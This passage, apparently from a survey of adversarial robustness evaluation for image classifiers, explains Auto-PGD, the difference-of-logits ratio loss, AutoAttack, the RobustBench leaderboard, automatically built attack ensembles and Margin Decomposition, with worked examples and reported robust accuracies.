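The mixing in step 3 is called momentum, and it dampens reversals. If a pixel went up by 0.04 on the last move and the new PGD step would take it down by 0.04, the pixel goes down by only 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six. With a budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At step 22, the attack halves its step size η if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. If it halves η at every checkpoint, η falls to ε/64 after step 93. With a budget of 1,000 steps, the first phase lasts ten times as long, so the attack explores for longer before its steps get smaller.

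The second halving rule catches a case that the first one misses. An attack might repeat a cycle in which the loss rises for three steps and drops back to its starting value on the fourth. Three-quarters of the steps raise the loss, so the first rule doesn't halve the step size, but the loss never exceeds the peak it reached in the first cycle.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on four adversarially trained networks. They gave PGD the same momentum as Auto-PGD, 1,000 steps and a choice of seven step sizes. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every budget from 25 to 1,000 steps, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. When Auto-PGD had a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

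The gain was smaller across all 43 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of them with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. But compared with the single variant that did best most often, it lowered average robust accuracy by less than one percentage point with either loss, to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the margin loss. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered average robust accuracy by more than four points. The choice of loss therefore matters more than the choice of search method, at least for an evaluator who already runs PGD with momentum, a sensible step size and five restarts.

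On most of the networks where Auto-PGD did worse than PGD, PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε, a size that works badly on other networks. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that following it closely doesn't help, and that PGD with such huge steps succeeds as a kind of informed random search.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

The new loss divides the margin by another difference between logits. If z_(1) is the largest logit and z_(3) the third largest, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is

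DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)), with the maximum over every wrong class i

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the DLR unchanged because the differences in its numerator and denominator stay the same. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant also leaves it unchanged, since the constant multiplies both differences and cancels. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, where the correct class has the highest logit, the DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. It is still −0.5 after adding 5 to each logit (7, 6 and 5) or multiplying each by 10 (20, 10 and 0).

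Cross-entropy lacks the second property. Multiplying these logits by 10 raises the probability of the correct class from 0.665 to 0.99995 and shrinks the wrong classes' weights in the gradient almost to zero. In extreme cases the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a network on which dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

While the classifier is right, the DLR lies between −1 and 0, and it turns positive only when the classifier is wrong. The denominator also affects the direction of the attack. At logits of 2, 1 and 0, the gradient of the DLR is

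0.5∇z_(2) − 0.25∇z_y − 0.25∇z_(3)

so the attack raises the runner-up and lowers both the correct class and the third class. The margin loss ignores the third class. Croce and Hein describe the effect as a preference for points where the runner-up is close to the correct class and well clear of the rest, because there the decision is about to change.

On average, the DLR did little better than the margin loss. With PGD, average robust accuracy was 50.47% for the DLR and 50.42% for the margin loss. With Auto-PGD, it was 48.53% and 49.46%. The DLR's advantage was that it failed less badly on individual networks. The margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the DLR did, and at most five points lower. For networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the choice of loss made hardly any difference.

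AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which aims at one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator has to change because t may be the third-ranked class. With the old denominator, the numerator and denominator would then be equal whenever the correct class ranks first, so the loss would be −1 everywhere nearby and its gradient would be zero.

The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset. An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, so all its restarts may end up trying the same one. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version did better on 35 of 36 networks, by up to 12.5 points. It had nine runs and the untargeted version had five, which may explain some of the smaller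 gaps. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

### FAB and Square Attack

PGD searches for a perturbation of size at most ε that raises the loss. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and it succeeds if that perturbation is no larger than ε. At each step, it approximates the logits as linear functions of the pixels, so that the boundary between two classes is flat, and calculates the shortest way to reach that boundary. On the two-input classifier from earlier, whose logits are linear, one step gives the exact distance to the boundary, about 0.067. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so FAB has to repeat the calculation from each new point it reaches.

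To find the nearest boundary, FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much time and memory on a dataset with hundreds of classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, which uses only the boundary between the correct class and one target class, and again runs it for nine targets. FAB uses the gradients of the logits rather than those of a loss, so an overconfident softmax doesn't weaken it, but it still fails if the logits' gradients are useless.

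Square Attack needs no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the network with the new image, and keeps the change only if the scores move closer to a mistake. The squares start large and shrink. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries, but the shrinking schedule is designed for 10,000, so the attack stops about halfway through that schedule.

AutoAttack combines its four attacks image by image. An image counts as robust only if the classifier gets it right after every attack, so the combined robust accuracy can never be higher than the lowest robust accuracy under any single attack.

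### The test on 49 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, 43 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and six against ℓ2, nearly all of them from recent conference papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for every network but one. The drop was over 10 points for 13 networks, and over 30 points for eight of those. The other 35 drops ranged from 0.09 to 9.15 points. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, but the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

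These drops measure how weak the original evaluations were, but not how much AutoAttack itself missed. The comparison is slightly uneven because some papers had tested only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few of the networks, but neither difference could explain a 30-point drop.

Their results for the separate attacks show which faults mattered. The "worst shortfall" is the largest gap, on any one network, between an attack and the best of the four:

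| Attack | Work per image | Networks below the published figure | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 9 × 100 steps | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 steps | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Croce and Hein's figure of 70 points for Square Attack is too low. A network reported only in their appendix kept 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack but 0.01% under targeted DLR, a gap of more than 88 points.

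Auto-PGD's better step sizes lowered fewer than half of the published accuracies when used with the old cross-entropy loss, but nearly all of them when used with the targeted DLR loss. The targeted DLR version was also the only one of the four attacks that never failed disastrously. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD left one network at 89.48% accuracy, while two of the other attacks reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

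The benefit of combining attacks is clearest on a CIFAR-10 network that Wang and Zhang trained in 2019 with bilateral adversarial training. Its published robust accuracy was 58.6%. Targeted DLR lowered this to 33.61%, FAB to 31.19%, and all four attacks together to 29.35%. Of the 10,000 test images, FAB missed 184 that another attack broke, and targeted DLR missed 426.

Targeted DLR alone came within 0.3 points of the full ensemble on 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, so the other attacks added very little on most networks. The other six networks all had published robust accuracies more than 20 points above AutoAttack's. Variety therefore helped most where the original evaluation had overestimated robustness most, but even there it lowered measured accuracy by less than five points, and most of the correction came from a single better attack.

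On MNIST, by contrast, Square Attack gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four attacks on eight of the nine networks and tied for lowest on the ninth. Square Attack is a black-box attack, and a black-box attack that beats white-box ones is a warning sign of gradient masking. The improvement on this dataset therefore probably reflects a fault in the networks' gradients more than a fault in the search.

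### Randomised defences

Croce and Hein changed AutoAttack's settings for nine networks, from three papers, that draw random numbers when they classify. Auto-PGD used the untargeted losses and averaged the gradient over 20 draws at each step. Square Attack made 1,000 attempts instead of 5,000 and kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 draws. They left out FAB because it stops at or just past the boundary between two classes, where a slightly different draw is likely to undo the network's mistake. They averaged the accuracy over five runs.

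AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all nine entries. The gap was over 10 points for seven of them, including three where it was over 25. Six of the nine entries are three networks from one paper, each tested at two values of ε, and Croce and Hein had to estimate that paper's published figures. The cross-entropy loss did slightly better than the DLR loss here. An attack using cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class even after the classifier has made a mistake, so the mistake is more likely to recur on the next random draw.

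The randomised version requires the evaluator to recognise that the defence is random and choose the number of draws, so it is no longer the same fixed procedure. Twenty draws were enough for these networks, but the flawed evaluations of diffusion-based purifiers show that an evaluator can easily average over too few.

### RobustBench

Researchers have mainly used AutoAttack to rank defences. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack under the same perturbation limits, ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on a fixed set of 5,000 ImageNet images. There is also an ℓ2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10. The organisers rerun each evaluation themselves. By the time of the paper they had more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 of the networks for download so that other researchers could test new attacks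 on them.

The RobustBench leaderboard excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that use random numbers, or that run an optimisation loop on each image. These restrictions correspond closely to the shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients that Athalye and colleagues had described. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack works reliably on such defences, and that a trustworthy ranking is more valuable than an inclusive one. They admit that the rules could bias research away from the excluded designs. AutoAttack became a standard partly because RobustBench excluded the defences that most need an adaptive attack.

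The k-Winners-Take-All network shows that these restrictions aren't enough. It meets them, since it has gradients, no randomness and no loop, but its output jumps after tiny changes to the image. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of that drop, after the gradient-based attacks had finished. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. The adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues had left an adversarially trained version with almost no robust accuracy.

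RobustBench responded by adding an automatic warning. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved, the program warns that its result may be unreliable, and the leaderboard marks the entry. At first, only the k-Winners-Take-All network was marked. The warning turns one of the usual signs of gradient masking into a rule, and it has the same limitation as that sign, because it does not appear when Square Attack fails too.

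The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has reached, and its organisers invite others to submit results from adaptive attacks. For the top entries in 2021, this figure was almost the same as the accuracy under AutoAttack. The first-placed network had 66.58% under AutoAttack, and its lowest known accuracy was 66.56%. The agreement is weaker evidence of AutoAttack's accuracy than it looks, because the lower figure came from adding one more PGD-style attack to AutoAttack, not from a close study of the network.

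AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so different evaluators should get almost exactly the same robust accuracy for a network, whatever their skill. Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation of four networks with four random seeds each, and the standard deviation of the robust accuracy was never more than 0.018 points.

### What AutoAttack costs

Published counts of AutoAttack's iterations don't agree. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives "at least 4900 iterations" without breaking the number down. Croce and Hein's settings give 100 + 900 + 900 = 1,900 gradient steps, followed by 5,000 queries for Square Attack, or 6,900 operations in all. (Their introduction mentions five restarts for each of three gradient-based attacks, which would make 1,500 steps, so there seems to have been more than one version.)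 The figure of at least 4,900 is correct for an image that survives to the end if each query counts as an iteration, but it is more than double the actual number if only gradient steps count.

A gradient step takes more computation than a query because it needs a backward pass through the network as well as a forward pass, while a query needs only the forward pass. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, 5,000 queries take about as long as 1,700 gradient steps. The total for a surviving image is then equivalent to about 3,600 gradient steps.

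Most test sets also contain many images that the attacks break, and RobustBench runs the four attacks in sequence, giving each one only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. For one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tables, 89.69% of the images are classified correctly before any attack, 61.74% survive cross-entropy, and at most 59.54% also survive targeted DLR. The average test image therefore takes at most about 1,180 gradient steps (0.8969 × 100 + 0.6174 × 900 + 0.5954 × 900) and about 2,980 queries.

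Robust networks therefore take longer to test. On a single V100 graphics processor, Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours to test a CIFAR-10 network with 62.82% robust accuracy and 15.1 hours for one of the same architecture with 78.80%, although the second test used the ℓ2 norm. An ImageNet network with 25.31% robust accuracy took 1.6 hours, but it was smaller and was tested on half as many images.

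On 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, a single 100-step attack with a different loss gave robust accuracies within 0.4 points of the figures that Yu and colleagues took from RobustBench. On the fifteenth, it gave 47.05%, compared with 39.76% on RobustBench. An evaluator who relied on the single attack would usually get a figure close to RobustBench's, but could not tell that this network was the exception without running more attacks.

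### Ensembles built automatically

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by hand. The RobustBench organisers promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack without adjustable settings consistently beat it using a similar amount of computation. Several groups have tried to build such an attack by letting a program choose the component attacks.

*Composite Adversarial Attacks*, by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), connects attacks in a chain, so that each one starts from the image the last one produced. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates, searches for chains that succeed often and take few steps. Mao and colleagues found it faster than two other common search methods. The approach has two drawbacks that AutoAttack avoids. Changes add up from one attack to the next, so the program has to trim them back to the limit, and the user has to choose among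 chains with different balances between strength and speed.

AutoAE, which Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) present in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, keeps the attacks separate, as AutoAttack does, and chooses them one at a time. At each stage it adds the attack and number of steps with the highest value of

(newly broken images) / (extra steps)

and stops when nothing adds a new image or the step limit runs out. Suppose attack A breaks 300 of 1,000 images in 100 steps, B breaks 350 in 200 steps, and C breaks 120 in 100 steps. AutoAE picks A first, at 3 images per step. If B then breaks only 40 images that A missed, it adds 0.2 images per step. If C breaks 60 that A missed, it adds 0.6. So C comes next, although B is much the stronger attack on its own. The rule favours variety without anybody having to define what makes two attacks different.

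Finding the best possible ensemble is NP-hard, but Liu, Peng and Tang prove that the rule produces an ensemble whose success rate, at its full budget, is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. The proof uses submodularity, the property that an attack never breaks more new images when added to an ensemble than when added to only part of it, because the other attacks may already have broken some of them. They also prove that the expected number of steps is at most four times the minimum. The guarantee is loose, since if the best ensemble broke half of the images, the rule's ensemble would be guaranteed to break only 32%. It also holds only for the network and the images on which AutoAE built the ensemble.

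The practical evidence is stronger. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and applied them unchanged to 45 leading RobustBench defences. Robust accuracy was no higher than under AutoAttack or Composite Adversarial Attacks in all cases but one, and in 29 cases it was lower than any on record. The ensembles were built from attacks already in AutoAttack, so the improvement came from choosing and weighting them better.

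In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) accept that attacks need many starting points but argue that random ones waste effort. Before the real attack begins, an existing method picks a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and moves the image to increase the weighted sum of its logits. On 11 defended networks, the weights behind successful starts were clearly biased, and the bias differed between networks. For some networks, the successful starts first made the classifier more confident in the correct class, which Liu, Cheng and colleagues suspect is a sign of gradient masking. Adaptive Auto Attack records the weights that work in its first round. In later rounds it uses their signs to guide the weights of two classes, the correct one and one picked at random, and draws all the other weights at random as before.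 It adapts automatically, unlike the adaptive attacks that a person designs after studying a defence.

Adaptive Auto Attack also stops attacking images it is unlikely to break. At every restart it ranks the images by their margin loss and drops a growing share of those with the lowest values, because images that eventually break tend to rank high. Dropped images count as robust, so a mistake in the ranking can only make the measured robust accuracy too high. On nearly 50 defences, Liu, Cheng and colleagues report a lower robust accuracy than existing methods in every case, with about a tenth of the steps on average. AutoAttack evidently uses its steps inefficiently, since it puts the same effort into images that are almost certain to survive.

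### A minimum standard

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the strongest possible attack, and Liu, Peng and Tang say much the same of AutoAE. The 49-network test supports that claim well, since running AutoAttack alone would have given a more accurate figure than the published one in 48 cases. The test gives much less support for treating the AutoAttack figure as a network's robust accuracy, as many people do. Yu and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard for benchmarking, but a paper that reports nothing else has met only the minimum.

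The k-Winners-Take-All result shows that the remaining error can exceed 18 points, even on a defence that satisfies all of RobustBench's rules. A fixed standard also makes it easy to select designs that happen to defeat its four attacks, and the RobustBench organisers ask for outside evaluations partly to prevent this.

Another criticism is that the standard is too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at ε = 8/255 the attack is "unrealistically strong", because it changes images so much that even simple detectors recognise nearly all of them. It also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises, while other methods do not. The criticism applies mainly to the threat model, which sets ε and gives the attacker no reason to avoid detection. A high detection rate against AutoAttack also does not show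 that a detector is safe. The detector in *The Odds Are Odd* caught most of the attacks in its own paper, but it caught none when Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack to evade it.

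## Loss terms that pull the attack in opposite directions

AutoAttack gained more from its new loss than from its better steps, so something must have been wrong with the old losses. Overconfidence can weaken cross-entropy but not the margin loss, so it can't be the whole explanation. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, blame the way a loss combines its parts. The gradient of the margin loss is a sum of two gradients:

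∇M = ∇z_m + ∇(−z_y)

Here z_m is the highest wrong-class logit and z_y is the correct-class logit. Following the first term raises z_m, and following the second lowers z_y. When the two terms have opposite signs at a pixel, the pixel moves in the direction of the larger one, even if the smaller one points towards an adversarial example. Their sum can therefore lead the attack away from a misclassification, even though both gradients are accurate and the defence hides neither.

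### An example with one input

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has one input, x, and two classes. The input starts at 0, where class 1 is correct, and the attacker can move it anywhere between −2 and +2. They draw the logits as curves, but these invented formulas behave in the same way:

- The wrong-class logit z_2 is 0.5 − x.
- The correct-class logit z_1 is 2 − 1.5x when x is above −0.2, and stays at 2.3 when x is lower.

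At x = 0, the margin loss z_2 − z_1 is −1.5, so the classifier is right. Increasing x lowers z_2 by 1 per unit and z_1 by 1.5 per unit, so the margin loss rises by 0.5 per unit. PGD therefore increases x until it reaches +2. There z_2 is −1.5 and z_1 is −1, so the margin loss is still negative, at −0.5, and the attack fails. An attack that maximized only z_2 would decrease x instead. At x = −2, z_2 is 2.5 and z_1 is 2.3, so that attack succeeds.

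Random restarts would make PGD succeed here, because 45% of starts fall below −0.2, and all of those lead to −2. Restarts helped much less on real networks. On a network trained with the adversarial interpolation defence, 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered robust accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%, while Ma and colleagues' attack lowered it to 45.07%.

Momentum usually makes an attack more effective by steadying its direction, as Durgule notes, but on three of the four networks tested it raised measured robust accuracy by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because momentum carries the attack further in the wrong direction. On the fourth network, however, it lowered robust accuracy by more than nine points.

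### The gradient imbalance ratio

To measure the conflict, Ma and colleagues define a gradient imbalance ratio for each image:

1. For every pixel, compute the derivative of z_m and the derivative of −z_y.
2. Keep only the pixels where the two derivatives have opposite signs.
3. Split these pixels into those where the z_m derivative is larger in absolute value and those where the −z_y derivative is larger.
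4. In each group, add up the absolute values of the combined derivative. Call the totals r_1 and r_2.
5. Divide the larger total by the smaller.

For an invented image with four pixels, the calculation looks like this:

| Pixel | Derivative of z_m | Derivative of −z_y | Sum | Larger term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 | no conflict |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 | −z_y |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −z_y |
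| 4 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 | z_m |

The z_m term outweighs the −z_y term only at pixel 4, so r_1 is 0.3. The −z_y term outweighs the z_m term at pixels 2 and 3, so r_2 is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. A network's ratio is the average over many images.

A ratio of 1 means that each term outweighs the other by the same total amount, but the terms can still pull in opposite directions. The ratio also depends on the size of the derivatives, whereas PGD uses only their signs.

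Ma and colleagues concede that the ratio can't predict how much an attack will overestimate robustness. It describes the gradient at one point and can fall as the attack proceeds. It also can't be used to rank defences by robustness. MART, a variant of adversarial training, has a higher ratio than two other defences in their study, but under the new attack it is 11 and 34 points more robust than those two.

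Ma and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by running PGD on each term separately, with 20 steps of size ε/4 on all the CIFAR-10 test images. On a network with standard adversarial training, whose ratio is low, either term alone gave a weaker attack than the full margin loss. On four networks with higher ratios, raising only the wrong-class logit made them misclassify more images than the margin loss did. This comparison is good evidence for the explanation because only the loss changed. For one image, the margin loss was flat in the direction that lowered the correct-class logit but rose steeply in the opposite direction, so the attack could succeed by *raising* the correct-class logit.

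### Margin Decomposition

The attack that Ma and colleagues built from this idea, Margin Decomposition (MD), has two stages:

1. Start from a random point in the box of allowed images.
2. For the first 20 of 100 steps, follow only one term. Successive restarts alternate between raising z_m and lowering z_y.
3. For the other 80 steps, follow the full margin loss.
4. Keep the image with the highest loss.

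In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and falls towards zero along a cosine curve. In the first stage, step k has size

α = ε · (1 + cos(π(k − 1)/20))

which is 2ε at step 1 and ε at step 11. The first stage works as a search for a good starting point, and the second looks for an actual mistake. On the adversarial interpolation network, leaving out the second stage raised robust accuracy by 0.65 points, and reversing the order of the stages raised it by about two points. Larger initial steps also made the attack clearly stronger.

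A multi-target version of MD replaces z_m with the logit of a chosen wrong class and attacks each wrong class in turn. The MD ensemble replaces Square Attack in AutoAttack with MD, and targeted DLR with multi-target MD, while keeping Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and FAB.

### Seventeen defences

Ma and colleagues tested 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. They compared MD with four untargeted attacks: PGD with cross-entropy, PGD with the margin loss, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, and output diversified initialization (ODI), which begins by increasing a randomly weighted sum of the logits. MD gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 17 networks, and on six of them it was more than two points below the best of the four. The figures for those six are robust accuracies in per cent:

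| Defence | PGD | Best of the four | MD | AutoAttack | MD ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 50.85 | 45.07 | 36.46 | 36.55 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 44.89 | 42.16 | 36.65 | 36.25 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20 | 44.73 | 39.39 | 36.61 | 36.48 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61 | 46.32 | 39.91 | 34.19 | 33.84 |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 47.96 | 46.39 | 43.82 | 41.51 | 41.34 |
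| Jacobian regularisation with one-step training | 19.36 | 19.36 | 17.32 | 16.55 | 16.51 |

(The max-margin row may mix two networks, because the paper's tables swap the clean accuracies of this defence and another one.)

The two-point threshold is arbitrary, since one of the remaining 11 networks fell by 1.96 points. The gap between PGD and MD separates the networks better. It is 20 to 28 points for the first four defences in the table, but about four points for max-margin training and two for Jacobian regularisation.

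ODI was the best of the four existing attacks on each of the first four defences, and it had already removed most of PGD's error there. The paper's 2023 journal version added FAB to the comparison. FAB beat MD by 1.11 points on the adversarial interpolation network. Only three networks still fell by more than two points, so the journal version lowered the threshold to one point, which 11 of the 24 networks exceeded.

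The advantage was even smaller when the attacks targeted each wrong class in turn. Multi-target MD beat targeted DLR on 12 of the 17 networks, but the two were within 0.06 points of each other on 13. The largest gain was 1.52 points, on bilateral adversarial training. On adversarial interpolation, robust accuracy was 37.53% under targeted DLR and 37.54% under multi-target MD, but 66.30% under a multi-target attack with the ordinary margin loss.

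That last gap is weaker evidence against the margin loss than it looks, because the attacks also used different step sizes. The margin-loss attack took constant steps of 0.8/255, while the other two started with steps 20 times as large. The experiment can't show how much of the 29-point gap came from the loss and how much from the step size. The comparison between PGD and MD has the same problem, because PGD also took constant steps of 0.8/255.

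The MD ensemble was only slightly stronger than AutoAttack. It gave a lower robust accuracy on 13 of the 17 networks, tied on two and gave a higher one on two, but its largest improvement was 0.40 points.

The gain may be larger on ImageNet. The journal version reports 40.26% for one vision transformer under MD alone, compared with 41.78% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure comes from RobustBench, so different test images could explain part of the difference.

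### Checks that miss the problem

Ma and colleagues ran Athalye and colleagues' five checks for obfuscated gradients on the four networks with the largest errors, and all four passed. Attacks with repeated steps succeeded more often than single-step attacks, and PGD with no effective limit on the size of the perturbation fooled the networks on every image. Drawing 100,000 random samples around each of 1,000 images found no adversarial images that PGD had missed. Adversarial images made on other networks succeeded only 9% to 11% of the time.

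The black-box check also used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by querying the network with randomly perturbed copies of the image. It succeeded on 24.8% of images against the adversarial interpolation network, and PGD succeeded on 27.52%. But SPSA estimates the gradient of a loss, so a misleading loss affects it too. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA the two-stage losses from MD, its success rate rose to 40.3%, well above white-box PGD's. The same change raised it from 28.2% to 45.6% on feature scattering and from 37.9% to 48.8% on sensible adversarial training. A black-box attack can therefore reveal this problem, as long as it doesn't use the same loss as the white-box attack.

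### Label smoothing

Ordinary training gives the correct class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing moves part of the correct class's target probability to the wrong classes, divided equally among them. Ma and colleagues suspect that label smoothing is a main cause of imbalanced gradients. A network trained this way learns to give all the wrong classes similar logits, which makes the gradients of those logits small, so the correct-class term dominates the margin loss.

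Ma and colleagues' first evidence is that the three defences with the largest gaps between PGD and MD (adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training) all use label smoothing. But these defences also build their training examples in unusual ways, and sensible adversarial training had a gap of more than 20 points without label smoothing. They suggest that this method affects the wrong classes much as label smoothing does, because it stops perturbing a training image once the loss reaches a threshold. They give comparable explanations for max-margin training and Jacobian regularisation, but they didn't test any of the three explanations separately.

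They did run a controlled test of label smoothing, by training the same kind of network with and without it. Half of the networks had ordinary training and half had adversarial training:

| Training | PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by nearly six points under PGD, but brought no improvement under MD. It also increased the gradient imbalance ratio, especially after ordinary training. Label smoothing can therefore make PGD overestimate robustness. The effect with adversarial training was much smaller than the 20 to 28 points seen on the published defences, so label smoothing alone probably doesn't explain those cases.

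The journal version repeated the test and found a weaker effect. With adversarial training, adding label smoothing widened the gap between PGD and MD from 0.94 to 2.07 points. In the earlier test, the gap had grown from 0.62 to 6.61 points.

The paper also ran MD with only the full margin loss, which helps to separate the effect of attacking the two terms separately from that of the step sizes. On the ordinarily trained network with label smoothing, robust accuracy was 7.87% under PGD, 0.13% under MD with only the full margin loss, and 0.06% under normal MD, so almost all of the reduction came without attacking the terms separately. On the adversarially trained networks, attacking them separately lowered robust accuracy by 1.77 points with label smoothing and by 2.16 points without it. If label smoothing made PGD overestimate robustness mainly by unbalancing the two terms, the reduction should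 have been larger with it.

The attack that only raised the wrong-class logit was the weakest single-loss attack on both adversarially trained networks, the reverse of the earlier result on the four published defences. The evidence that label smoothing inflates robustness measured with PGD is therefore stronger than the evidence that imbalanced gradients cause the inflation.

Softer labels may also have real benefits. *Soften to Defend* (2024) proposes refining the training labels to reduce memorisation and, with it, robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust on new images than on training images. But label smoothing can raise the robustness measured with PGD without making a network more robust, so any such gain has to be checked with a stronger attack.

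### Units that switch during the attack

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) look for obstacles to gradient-based attacks in ordinary networks, including ones with no defence. They find that rounding spoils the gradient when the loss is too close to zero, and they identify two other problems, one in the networks' units and one in the number of steps an attack needs.

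Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient passes only through the active units. If a unit's input is −0.1, its output is zero and it contributes nothing to the gradient. A step that raises the input by 0.15 switches the unit on with an output of 0.05, and the network then computes a different function from the one used to calculate the gradient. Max-pooling has a similar problem because it passes on only the largest of a group of values, and a perturbation can change which value is largest.

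On a small CIFAR-10 network, one gradient step with ε = 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs and 20.60% of the max-pooling units. K-Winners-Take-All is designed to cause this kind of switching, but here standard components cause it.

Lee and Chandrakasan's remedy is BPDA, the substitution method from the attacks on obfuscated gradients. For the backward pass, they replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve whose simplest form is log(1 + exp(v)). At an input of −0.1 its slope is nearly one half, so the gradient includes units that are about to switch on. They replace max-pooling with

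(v_1^p + … + v_n^p)^(1/p), with p = 5

which gives every value in the group some of the gradient. If a group contains 1.0 and 0.9, the second value gets about 66% as much gradient as the first, where max-pooling would give it none.

The gains depended heavily on the attack. These are robust accuracies at ε = 4/255, before and after the substitution:

| Network and data | Single step | PGD |
|---|---|---|
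| WideResNet, house numbers | 49.74% → 39.69% | 4.06% → 3.79% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 21.90% → 15.87% | 0.02% → 0.02% |
| WideResNet, small ImageNet pictures | 19.78% → 18.24% | 2.02% → 1.58% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 19.50% → 18.41% | 2.55% → 2.54% |

PGD gained less than half a point on all eight networks that Lee and Chandrakasan tested. It takes smaller steps, which switch fewer units, and it recomputes the gradient after each one. The single-step gains are slightly inflated because Lee and Chandrakasan applied the substitution only to images that had survived the ordinary attack, so those images were attacked twice. They gave the random attacks extra starts to compensate, but a single-step attack without randomness can't benefit from a second try.

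### Networks that need more steps

Some training methods produce networks on which attacks make slow progress. A common example is weight decay, which penalises large weights. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with weight decay that increased during training, then attacked it with PGD under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. After five steps, the network had 7.11% robust accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without weight decay. This apparent benefit came from stopping the attack too early, since the network's robust accuracy was below 0.1% after 100 steps.

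Using more steps is the obvious solution, but Lee and Chandrakasan also looked for better starting points. They noticed that successful attacks tended to start where the loss and its gradient changed quickly, so they chose starts using the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its gradient changes. For a random direction d and a small distance δ, they approximate the curvature along d as

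H·d ≈ (∇L(x + δd) − ∇L(x)) / δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Multiplying by H stretches a vector most along the direction of greatest curvature, so the result tends to point closer to that direction than d did. PGD then starts a distance ε away in the resulting direction.

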